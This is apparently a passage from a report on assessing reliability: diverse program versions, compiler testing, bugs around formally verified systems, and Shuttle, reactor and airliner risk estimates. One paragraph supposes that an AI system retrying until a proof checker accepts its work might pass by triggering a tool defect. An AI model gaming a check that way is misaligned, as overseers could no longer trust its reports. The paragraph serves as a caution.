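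Changing the model or the language often did not change which inputs a program failed on. Twenty-one versions failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these versions, both failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual cause was a faulty shortcut for deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

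Majority voting among three programs reduced the average from 387 failures per million to 131. This gain is only threefold, and it came mostly from outvoting one bad program that had failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so discarding the worst one would have achieved over 80% of the improvement. Voting still has the advantage of working without anyone knowing which program is the worst. But it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and some trios still failed on 419 inputs.

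The three experiments therefore give average gains of 19-fold, 30-fold and threefold for the same arrangement of three versions. An engineer who took any of these as the standard gain from diversity could be wrong by a factor of ten on the next project.

Errors in different C compilers, which translate C programs into machine instructions, seem to be much less correlated. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest that most compiler bugs lie in the stages that work on an internal form of the program, which differs greatly between compilers.

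### Random tests of a proved compiler

Yang and colleagues used this diversity to find bugs. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the translations and compared the outputs. If one compiler's translation gave a different output from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two open-source compilers they tested most.

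They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had used a computer to check a mathematical proof that its central stages were correct. Such a proof implies that those stages contain no errors, as long as its assumptions hold, but it doesn't express reliability as a percentage.

Csmith did find errors in CompCert. Six of them made it silently produce wrong code, and all six were in the first stage, which the proof did not cover. In one case, a function tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the translated program evaluated this as false. Two more errors came from the proof's description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. These two did less harm because the next tool rejected the oversized numbers.

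Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's proved stages. They found bugs in the middle stages of all ten other compilers, including 49 of the 79 bugs they found in GCC. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the first stage, testing that used about six years of processor time found no wrong-code errors in the version then under development.

This is much stronger evidence than a shutdown system's record of no failures in ten demands, because the same tests exposed errors in the same part of every comparable compiler. But it covers only the kinds of program Csmith could generate, which at the time excluded those with floating-point arithmetic or recursion. Some or all of the result could also be due to unusually careful developers rather than the proof, though they would have needed to be far more careful than those of ten other compilers.

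### The code around the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three formally verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and follows a protocol, a set of rules that keeps the copies consistent when messages arrive late or a computer crashes. Such protocols are hard to program correctly. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing the code and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

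| Where the errors were | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Proved code | 0 | 0 |
| Specification, or description of the surroundings | 2 | 2 |
| Tools that carry out or check the proof | 3 | none reported |
| Code outside the proof | 11 | 6 |

(Yang and colleagues also found a handful of inputs that crashed CompCert, which the table leaves out.)

The 11 bugs outside the proof were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's layer assumed that a user's request always arrives in one piece, so a request that arrived in two crashed the server. Chapar's proof assumed a network that never loses or repeats a message, but its developers sent messages by a method that allows both. As a result, a user could see a reply before the message it answered.

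The tool bugs were potentially worse. If the program that searched for proofs crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the code had passed, even if the code contained a false assertion. Another bug, a mismatch between 32-bit and 64-bit files, caused such crashes.

One of the two specification bugs was partly a matter of opinion. IronFleet's server carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the code still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant the specification to guarantee exactly-once execution.

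The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, but it doesn't show how much more reliable the whole system became. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of the more serious bug reports from four distributed systems without proofs, and found only 12 of about 550 bugs in the protocols. Most of the 550 involved storage on a single computer or tools for managing the system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the four systems were much larger and had many more users. Still, if these proportions are typical, a proof that removed every protocol bug would remove about 2% of the bugs. As with the IBM faults, a small share of the bugs could cause a large share of the failures, but Fonseca and colleagues didn't count failures.

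Programmers often prove less than these developers did. The testing company Antithesis describes bugs in programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses, even though Raft has a formal specification. Humans and AI models can still make mistakes when they turn a sound design into code.

Even if an AI system also writes the proof, a sound checker will reject any invalid step. But the specification may be wrong, and code outside the proof may contain bugs. Fonseca and colleagues note that errors in the tools matter more when the programmer is an adversary. Such errors could also matter more when an AI system keeps trying until the checker accepts its work, because it might succeed by triggering a defect like the one in IronFleet's build tool.

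### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to express confidence in a proof as a probability and combine it with the reliability of a second version. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. Channel A is complex and will fail occasionally. Channel B is so simple that engineers may be able to prove it perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. For channel B, the method uses the probability that it is not perfect.

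The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. That gives

chance that the system fails ≤ (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)

This multiplication is valid, unlike the earlier one. If B failed on a particular demand, that would be evidence that the demand was hard and that A might fail on it too. But imperfection is a property of B as a whole, so once the two probabilities are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether the present demand is hard for A.

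In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and an assessor's doubts about them may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the plant needed, the assessor should also worry about B. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, continue to work on this problem. Littlewood and Rushby's solution is to add a separate allowance, C, for causes that would defeat both channels:

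chance that the system fails ≤ C + (chance that A fails) × (chance that B is imperfect)

They suggest one in 100,000 for C, one in 1,000 for A's failure and one in 100 for B's imperfection, which gives a total of about one in 50,000. Improving A and B to one in 10,000 each would make their product one in 100 million, but the total would still be just over one in 100,000 because of C. At Sizewell B, for example, multiplying the requirements for the two protection systems, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, would give one in ten million, but British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no better than one in 100,000 for causes that both might share.

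An incident in 2005 illustrates such a cause. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, though other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. The selected computer had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system used its readings only if both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a single mistake in how the designers chose to judge the computers' health, so neither the duplicate computer nor the independent monitor gave any protection against it.

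An assessor would have to supply all three numbers. Testing can support the number for A, but the other two depend largely on judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability between one in 100 and one in 10,000 that B is imperfect to be credible, but acknowledge that there is "no experience" in assessing such probabilities.

The studies of proved software provide a rough comparison. Three of the four proved systems (Verdi, Chapar and CompCert) crashed or gave wrong results because of code outside the proof. Nobody had estimated their chances of being perfect, but an estimate of a 1% chance of imperfection for each would have been badly overconfident. Littlewood and Rushby have much simpler programs in mind and count only failures that affect safety, so their 1% could still be right. However, their definition of a channel includes everything it needs to do its job, so it covers the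 supporting code, where most of the bugs were.

*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes basing this probability on how earlier, similar systems performed in use. Under the rule Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, an assessor would need 98 earlier systems, all perfect, to put the chance of imperfection at 1%. The assessor would also have to know that each one was perfect, which a failure-free operating record cannot show.

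## The Space Shuttle, reactors and airliners: estimates against accident records

Accidents are easy to observe, unlike the perfection of a system. Engineers estimated the risks of the Space Shuttle, nuclear reactors and airliners before serious accidents happened to each, and some of those estimates turned out to be badly wrong.

Accidents are so rare that observed rates are always uncertain, so each rate below comes with a 95% range. If the true rate were at the low end of the range, there would be a 2.5% chance of at least as many accidents as were observed, and if it were at the high end, there would be a 2.5% chance of that many or fewer. With two accidents, the high end is about 30 times the low end.

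### One in 100,000 or one in 100

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke up during launch in 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of one in 68, with an uncertainty range from one in 560 to one in 19.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and crew at roughly one in 100, while NASA's managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

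*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, gives two earlier estimates. In 1982 the J. H. Wiggins company used engineering judgement to estimate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax, who relied more on failure data, estimated about one in 35.

| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights, if the estimate was right |
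|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Wiggins, low figure | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Wiggins, high figure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 120 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 90% |

Challenger alone was enough to refute the managers' estimate of one in 100,000, which implied a one in 4,000 chance of any loss in the first 25 flights. But two accidents are too few to show whether the engineers or Weatherwax came closer, because exactly two losses are only about 1.5 times as likely at the engineers' one in 100 as at Weatherwax's one in 35. Weatherwax's estimate is the more impressive forecast because it predates Challenger, whereas Feynman collected the engineers' opinions afterwards.

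The managers had data on earlier rockets. Feynman describes a safety officer who studied nearly 2,900 earlier flights and found 121 failures, or one in 24 (range one in 29 to one in 20). Feynman thought a failure rate of one in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and perhaps a little lower than one in 100 with special care. Each Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials answered that the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether this meant the chance was close to 1 or ought to be.

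In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones recounts that NASA needed a risk estimate when the Shuttle was due to launch a spacecraft containing plutonium. The first study found that solid rockets had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set this aside and assumed one in 1,000, or even one in 10,000, as an "engineering judgment". A later internal analysis put the chance of a booster failure, the kind that destroyed Challenger, at one in 100,000. Feynman reports that managers gave the same figure for the main engines and for the whole vehicle. It can't have been right for all three, because the risk to the vehicle includes the risks from its boosters and engines.

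The Shuttle flew 270 boosters and one failed, which is consistent with a failure rate between one in 11,000 and one in 49. Feynman's estimate of one in 50 for mature rockets is just inside that range, though NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, which presumably made them more reliable.

NASA had some reason to distrust risk analysis. Jones reports that an assessment during the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5%, and that the agency's head stopped such work for fear that the numbers would reduce public support. Six of the seven Apollo crews sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven returned. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the probability of at least six successes in seven would be about one in ten million. That estimate was therefore roughly as wrong as the managers' estimate, in the opposite direction. It may have described an early design that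 engineers then improved because the danger was obvious, in which case it was not a forecast of the missions that flew.

### Twenty-four successes and four opinions about an engine

Before Challenger, officials cited the Shuttle's successful flights as evidence that it was safe. Twenty-four successes are weak evidence of that, because if the chance of losing the Shuttle were 1 in 100 per flight, it would still complete 24 flights about 79% of the time. Even at 1 in 10 per flight, it would do so about 8% of the time.

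The flights provided better evidence than the count of successes. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant nobody understood the joint. An assessor who counts only losses ignores near misses, which are often the only information available when reliability is high.

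Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail on a mission. NASA's managers gave one in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers one in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center one in 300, and an independent consultant one or two in 100. Feynman also made an estimate from test data, in which the engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. If there were at least one more serious failure in the next 250,000 seconds, and each engine ran for 500 seconds per mission, the chance of failure would be at least one in 500 per engine per mission.

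The engines never caused the loss of a Shuttle in 135 flights. That record is consistent with a loss rate anywhere from zero to one in 37 flights, a range that contains all four estimates. Even if the consultant's two in 100 were correct, there would be about a 7% chance of no losses. The record therefore can't show which estimate was right, although they differed by a factor of over 1,000.

### NASA's later risk assessments

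After Challenger, NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability of each from failure data and expert judgement, and add up the probabilities. Benjamin and colleagues report an estimated accident probability of one in 131 from the 1995 assessment and one in 234 from an unpublished 1998 assessment.

Only flights after an estimate can test it as a forecast. About 60 flights followed the 1995 assessment, and Columbia was lost on one of them. If the risk of loss was one in 131 per flight, as that assessment estimated, the chance of at least one loss was about 37%. About 40 flights, including Columbia's last, followed the 1998 assessment. At its estimate of one in 234, the chance of at least one loss was about 16%. The accident makes both estimates look worse but doesn't refute either.

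The 1995 figure also left out small meteoroids and orbital debris. NASA's guideline allowed a risk of up to one in 200 per mission from these. The National Academies calculated that adding this risk would raise the total from about one in 140 to about one in 80. By 2009 orbital debris was the largest single item in NASA's assessment, at one in 277, or about 31% of the total. An analyst could have been perfectly calibrated about every hazard on the 1995 list and still have greatly underestimated the Shuttle's total risk.

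In 2009, the total estimated risk of losing a Shuttle was one in 85 per flight, with a 90% range from one in 123 to one in 59. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues wrote in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that this agreed well with the record of two losses in 129 flights, or one in 65. The agreement is very weak evidence that the estimate was accurate, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built the model. They were also estimating the risk of the improved Shuttle of 2009, while the one in 65 is an average over three decades of riskier Shuttles. The six later flights are too few to test the estimate, because at one in 85 there was a 93% chance that all six would succeed.

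The same assessment includes an estimated gain from an assurance technique. Between the 2006 and 2009 versions, the estimated risk from debris striking the Shuttle during launch fell by 70%, from one in 250 to one in 840. Hamlin and colleagues attribute half of this reduction to measures that stopped foam from coming loose and half to inspecting the heat shield in orbit, with the option of repairing it or rescuing the crew. They therefore estimated that inspection plus rescue removed about a third of the original debris risk. No crew ever needed rescuing, so this estimate was never tested.

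### How the risk fell, in hindsight

In 2011 NASA used its latest model to calculate what the risk had been at earlier points in the programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk had fallen almost tenfold. This is a rare attempt to estimate a reliability gain over the whole life of a system. The percentages below are from Benjamin and colleagues, who analysed the series.

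| Stage | Estimated chance of losing the crew | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| First flight, 1981 | 1 in 12 | – |
| Flights leading up to Challenger | about 1 in 10 | – |
| Return to flight, 1988 | down about 40%, to roughly 1 in 17 | redesign after Challenger |
| Late 1998 | up about 80% after several earlier falls | NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam, and more debris hit the Shuttle |
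| Return to flight, 2005 | down about 35% from before Columbia | changes after Columbia |
| One of the last flights, 2011 | 1 in 90 | – |

According to Hamlin, the Shuttle's risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody was working on the faults that mattered most, and then it fell in steps after the accidents. Engineers often assume instead that reliability improves a little with each flight as faults are found. The risk also sometimes rose, and a follow-up article, also called *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), lists the causes of these increases, including disabling the ejection seats and an engine upgrade with unintended effects.

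The evidence for the tenfold gain comes from the model, and the accident record adds almost none. One Shuttle was lost in the first 25 flights (a risk per flight of between one in 990 and one in five) and one in the next 110 (between one in 4,300 and one in 20). If the risk had never changed, at least one of the two losses would still have fallen in the first 25 flights about a third of the time.

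The model may also overestimate the risk of the early flights. At a risk of one in 10 per flight, NASA should have expected 2.5 losses in the first 25 flights. Applying the final risk of one in 90 to the other 110 flights adds 1.2, for a total of 3.7. With that total, two or fewer losses would happen about 28% of the time, so the accident record does not rule out the model's estimates. However, the estimates imply a total higher than 3.7, because the risk took years to fall to one in 90.

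To estimate how much of the series is hindsight, Benjamin and colleagues removed what the two accidents had taught, replacing the early probabilities of booster failure and debris damage with the much lower modern ones. The original risk estimate was about five times the recalculated one before the 25th flight and about three times before the 87th. On these figures, a careful assessment in early 1986 would have found a risk of about one in 50 when the true risk was about one in 10, and most of the later improvement came from removing dangers that the accidents had exposed.

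I would not take the factor of five too literally. The modern probabilities are low partly because NASA fixed the boosters and the foam, and an analyst in 1986 would have had no particular reason to choose those probabilities.

Weatherwax's estimate is evidence on whether anyone in the early 1980s could have known the danger. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reports a newspaper interview in which the Shuttle's programme manager said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time". (The newspaper gave one in nine for each of the first nine flights, slightly worse than NASA's one in 12 for the first.) Nobody could have known the exact figure, but Weatherwax's estimate was within a factor of four of it, and both accidents came from problems that engineers had already noticed and underrated.

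Rockets in general offer a cleaner measure of improvement because so many have failed. Benjamin and colleagues compiled launches of 19 rocket families up to 1999. In the 15 families with at least five launches, 21 of the first 75 launches (five per family) failed, or 28% (range 18% to 40%). Over all launches of the 19 families, 251 of 3,665 failed, or 6.8% (range 6% to 8%). This fourfold difference comes from counts rather than a model. But it can't be attributed to any one activity, because designers, testers and launch crews were all learning at once.

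The Shuttle's software went through the same process and never caused a loss. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites NASA's figures for the risk of a fatal software error, which were one in 600 on the first flight and one in 4,400 near the end of the program. Programmers had corrected 2,764 errors before the first flight, and Orr estimates that about 55 of these could have killed the crew. When Challenger was lost, the software still contained over 300 errors that were found during the next 25 years. One of them, present on 24 flights, would have cut off fuel to the steering jets, but only if a particular kind of emergency developed within about a second and a half of another operation. The record of 135 flights without a loss caused by software is too short to show whether the risk was one in 4,400, one in 600 or even one in 40.

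### Reactor meltdowns

Nuclear reactors have a longer record. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US government published in 1975, was the first full assessment of this kind for a nuclear plant. It put the chance of a core melting, when the fuel overheats and is badly damaged, at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in that time, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011:

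3 / 15,080 ≈ 1 in 5,000 reactor-years

This is four times the predicted rate. But three reactors melted at Fukushima. (Benjamin and colleagues' footnote has two reactors and a fuel pool, which is a mistake.) Counting reactors instead of accidents gives

5 / 15,080 ≈ 1 in 3,000 reactor-years

or nearly seven times the predicted rate. The choice matters more than it might seem to, as do two others in this table.

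| What counts | Events | Reactor-years | Observed rate | 95% range | Chance of this many or more if the study was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, worldwide | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 4% |
| Melted reactors, worldwide | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9,300 to 1 in 1,300 | 0.1% |
| Accidents, United States only | 1 | roughly 3,800 | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 680 | 17% |
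| Accidents from causes the study covered | 1 | 15,080 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 2,700 | 53% |

A single tsunami caused three of the five reactor meltdowns, but the calculation that appears to refute the study treats all five as independent. Counting accidents instead of reactors is statistically fairer, and it puts the prediction just inside the range. The count of five is still the relevant one for someone who wants to know how many reactors will be destroyed. Adding partial meltdowns at early plants, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966, would raise the rate further.

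The nuclear industry reasonably objects that plants and designs differ too much for one average. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no Western regulator would have licensed, and the study was about American reactors. Without Chernobyl, there are two accidents and the rate is about one in 7,500 (range one in 62,000 to one in 2,100), which doesn't contradict the study. But each exclusion leaves less evidence, and with American plants alone the range is so wide that the study could have been wrong by a factor of 20 without anyone noticing.

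Later assessments of individual plants support the claim that plants differ. *Severe Accident Risks*, a 1990 NRC study of five American plants, gave average estimates for accidents starting inside the plant that ranged from about one in 250,000 reactor-years at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about one in 3,000 at Zion in Illinois. An industry-wide accident count tests only the average of such estimates. Confirming a rate of one meltdown in 100,000 reactor-years at 95% confidence would require 400 identical reactors to run for 750 years without a meltdown.

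In the last row of the table, Benjamin and colleagues instead exclude Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, arguing that only Fukushima came from a risk that analysts had recognised. At Three Mile Island the operators lacked instruments to diagnose the problem, and at Chernobyl they took actions that no risk assessment of the time included. The remaining rate, one in 15,000, is close to the prediction. This suggests that the study's main fault was the risks it left out rather than the probabilities it gave. But the close match is a weak defence of the study, because any forecast will look good after one removes the accidents it failed to foresee.

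They also point out that the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000 reactor-years (range one in 17,000 to one in 550). They conclude that the risk was originally four to ten times the study's figure. The tenfold figure is doubtful because it comes from ending the observation period soon after an accident, which makes almost any rate look high.

### Pumps and valves

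A plant's risk assessment combines the failure rates of its parts, and pumps and valves fail often enough for operators to count the failures. If the experts were overconfident about these rates, their overconfidence would also affect the estimate of the plant's total risk.

The Reactor Safety Study gave each failure rate as a 90% range. In 1980 George Apostolakis and colleagues proposed treating the ends of such ranges as the 20th and 80th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th, on the grounds that experts make their ranges too narrow. A 90% range would then really be a 60% range. For a log-normal distribution, the adjustment nearly doubles the spread:

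new spread / old spread = 1.645 / 0.842 ≈ 1.95

The change widens a range whose top is 10 times its bottom until the top is about 90 times the bottom. Several plant assessments adopted it. Harry Martz objected in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses* (1984) that it often widened the ranges too much. In one case, Martz found that the largest justifiable change was to treat the ends as the 12th and 88th percentiles, which would turn a factor of 10 into about 25.

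Ali Mosleh, Vicki Bier and Apostolakis returned to the use of expert failure rates in 1988, in *A Critique of Current Practice for the Use of Expert Opinions in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. Plant records include failures of parts like these, so analysts can check an estimated range against them and argue about how much to widen it. They could not have done this for meltdowns in 1975, because there was no comparable record.

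### Flight software that nobody could have tested enough

Airliners are the case where a very strong claim seems to have come true. A catastrophic failure is supposed to happen less than once in a billion flying hours. No test could support a claim that strong, but for decades investigators did not blame any fatal airliner crash on flight software that failed to do what its designers had specified.

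In one close call in 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched sharply downward over the Indian Ocean, seriously injuring several people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the flight control software could not handle a particular pattern of false readings from a sensor unit. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and the similar A340s. With one event in 28 million hours, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from one in 1.1 billion hours to one in 5 million. The same 28 million hours without a fatal accident support only the conclusion that the fatal accident rate is below about one in 9 million hours, at 95% confidence. That limit is over 100 times the required rate.

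Why has the software done so well? John Rushby, the co-author of the work on the probability of perfection, gives much of the credit to development standards such as DO-178C, while admitting in *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software* (2011) that it is hard to say which parts of them do the work. Rushby and others have an argument for how a standard could justify so much confidence, although DO-178C itself claims no failure rate. Suppose careful development gives software a probability q of having no dangerous faults, and that faulty software fails at a rate λ per hour. Then

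chance of no failure in t hours = q + (1 − q) × e^(−λt)

The chance that a fleet has no dangerous software failure never drops below q, however long the fleet flies. If q is 90%, that chance is at least 90% over a million flight hours or a billion.

John Downer, a sociologist of technology, doubts that standards or tests can establish such figures. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), he argues that manufacturers know their aircraft are reliable because they change designs slowly, have enormous numbers of aircraft in service and investigate every accident. Most of what they learn from one airliner applies to the next. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and there have been few accidents to learn from, so Downer thinks their makers can't know as much about reliability, even if the paperwork looks similar.

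The Qantas incident fits both accounts. No test revealed the fault, and engineers corrected it only after it had injured people, as Downer would expect. But the fault took 28 million hours to appear, so the software must have been extremely reliable when it entered service, before anyone had much experience of it. Software built to the same standards, but with a new function and little service history, would better separate the two explanations.

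### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. MCAS originally relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board examined Boeing's safety assessment, which had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The rating assumed that pilots would notice the nose going down, counter it at once with the ordinary controls and follow a procedure they already knew. Boeing tested this assumption by making the nose go down in a simulator, but did not simulate the sensor failure that caused this in the real accidents and also set off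 several other warnings. Investigators for a US House committee later reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken over ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

The estimated crash rate depends heavily on the assumption about how often crews recover. For example, if false readings set off MCAS once in a million hours and one crew in 100 fails to recover, there will be a crash every 100 million hours on average. If half of all crews fail, there will be one every 2 million hours, even with the same software and sensor.

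After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration told pilots how to respond to the fault and estimated the remaining risk. According to the House investigators, it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would now respond correctly. The next crew known to have faced the fault was in the second crash. One failure in one attempt gives a range of 2.5% to 100% for the failure rate, which just excludes the assumed 1%. Including the two crews who faced the fault before the warning, one of whom landed safely, gives two failures in three attempts (range 9% to 99%). These results make a 1% failure rate very hard to believe, but three flights are far too few to establish the actual rate.

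Downer's supporters can point out that the problem arose in the part of the aircraft with the least service history. Rushby's can reply that the software did what Boeing had specified, so the standard for writing software worked and the mistake was in the specification and the assessment behind it. On that reading, flight software still has a clean record. But an accident count that leaves out passengers killed when software flew their aircraft into the ground has the same weakness as a count of meltdowns that leaves out Chernobyl.

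## Which ways of asking experts give better calibrated answers

Accident records come too late to correct the estimate used to approve a system for service. An organisation that needs a percentage before then can still choose how to ask experts for it. Researchers have compared ways of asking by including questions whose answers they could check, but few of those questions concerned software or rare failures.

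### One expert at a time

The simplest method is to ask one expert for a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, as the NRC team did. People who state a best guess first tend to stay too close to it when they add a range. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017), a review of expert judgement in safety work, reports that asking for the upper and lower limits first reduces this effect. Another method is to fix the intervals and ask how probable each one is. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2022) notes that people find this easier than naming percentiles, but that studies disagree about which gives better answers. Odds seem to be a bad choice for beginners. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes an experiment in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave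 probabilities than when they gave odds.

Practice with feedback probably matters more than wording. Wright and colleagues list groups who did well (weather forecasters, bridge players, forecasters of interest rates) and groups who did badly (clinical psychologists, judges of maize). Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet they were no better than the public at judging how often certain hands occur, perhaps because their job doesn't require them to pay attention to those frequencies.

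Feedback can also mislead. Wright and colleagues quote the example of a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly, gives them poor service and then gets poor tips. Similarly, a reviewer who expects trouble in one module may read it more carefully, find more defects there and conclude that the expectation was right.

Analysts often split a hard question into easier ones and multiply the answers, as in a safety case. This makes the probabilities consistent with one another, but it did not make them better calibrated in the experiments that Wright and colleagues review. If the answers share a bias, multiplying them makes it worse.

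### Averaging several experts

The usual next step is to ask several experts and average their estimates, giving each the same weight. If two experts estimate that a review catches 60% and 90% of the defects, and the truth is 70%, their errors are 10 and 20 points. Their average, 75%, is off by only 5 points because one estimate was too low and the other too high. If both had been too high, at 80% and 90%, the average would be off by 15 points, which is the average of their two errors. Rae and Alexander recommend averaging because it is never worse, on average, than picking one of the experts at random.

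When experts give ranges, averaging their percentiles can produce a very different result from averaging their probabilities. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities puts half the weight near each expert's answer, so the combined range runs from about 0 to 11 and shows the disagreement. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging percentiles a common and severe mistake.

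The second procedure also gives better single-number answers. In one of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Over 570 such questions, averaging the medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as averaging the distributions and then taking the median. (The paper calls this a 46% reduction in error, but going from 1.46 to 1 is a reduction of about 32%.)

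In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels with 698 experts and found that averaging their medians was barely better than picking an expert at random. The average error was about 23,000 times the true value. In the 49 panels of the earlier study, averaging the distributions reduced the average error to 3.8 times the true value. These averages exaggerate the difference because a few very large misses dominate them, including one forecast wrong by eight orders of magnitude. The ratio of 1.46 is a better guide to an ordinary question.

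Larger panels did not have smaller errors. One reason is that experts in the same field tend to be wrong in the same direction. Cooke measured where each true answer fell in each expert's distribution, and these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If errors are correlated to that extent, averaging ten experts reduces random error only as much as averaging 2.2 independent ones:

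10 / (1 + 9 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Even an unlimited number of experts would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39). Agreement within a panel was not a sign of accuracy, because experts who agreed with their colleagues were better calibrated in good panels but worse calibrated in bad ones.

### Letting the experts talk

Averaging loses the reasons behind the numbers. In the Delphi method, the organiser collects each expert's estimate and reasons privately, sends everyone an anonymous summary and asks for revised estimates, repeating this until the answers settle. Anonymity is meant to give good arguments more influence than seniority or a loud voice. (The twelve safety assessors could talk to one another directly in their Delphi phase, so they had less of this protection.)

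The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings the experts together with a facilitator. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the steps:

1. The facilitator teaches the experts about probability and has them practise on a toy problem.
2. The experts declare their interests and list the evidence they have.
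3. Each privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles).
4. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's figures and shows all the curves to the group.
5. The experts discuss why they differ and agree on one distribution. If they can't settle on a shared opinion, they describe what a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would believe.
6. The facilitator tells them what the agreed curve implies, and they adjust it if the implications look wrong.

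In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts research the question and answer privately, see one another's anonymous answers, discuss them and then answer privately again. The organiser averages the second answers, so the experts don't have to agree. Organisers can also score both rounds to measure what the discussion added.

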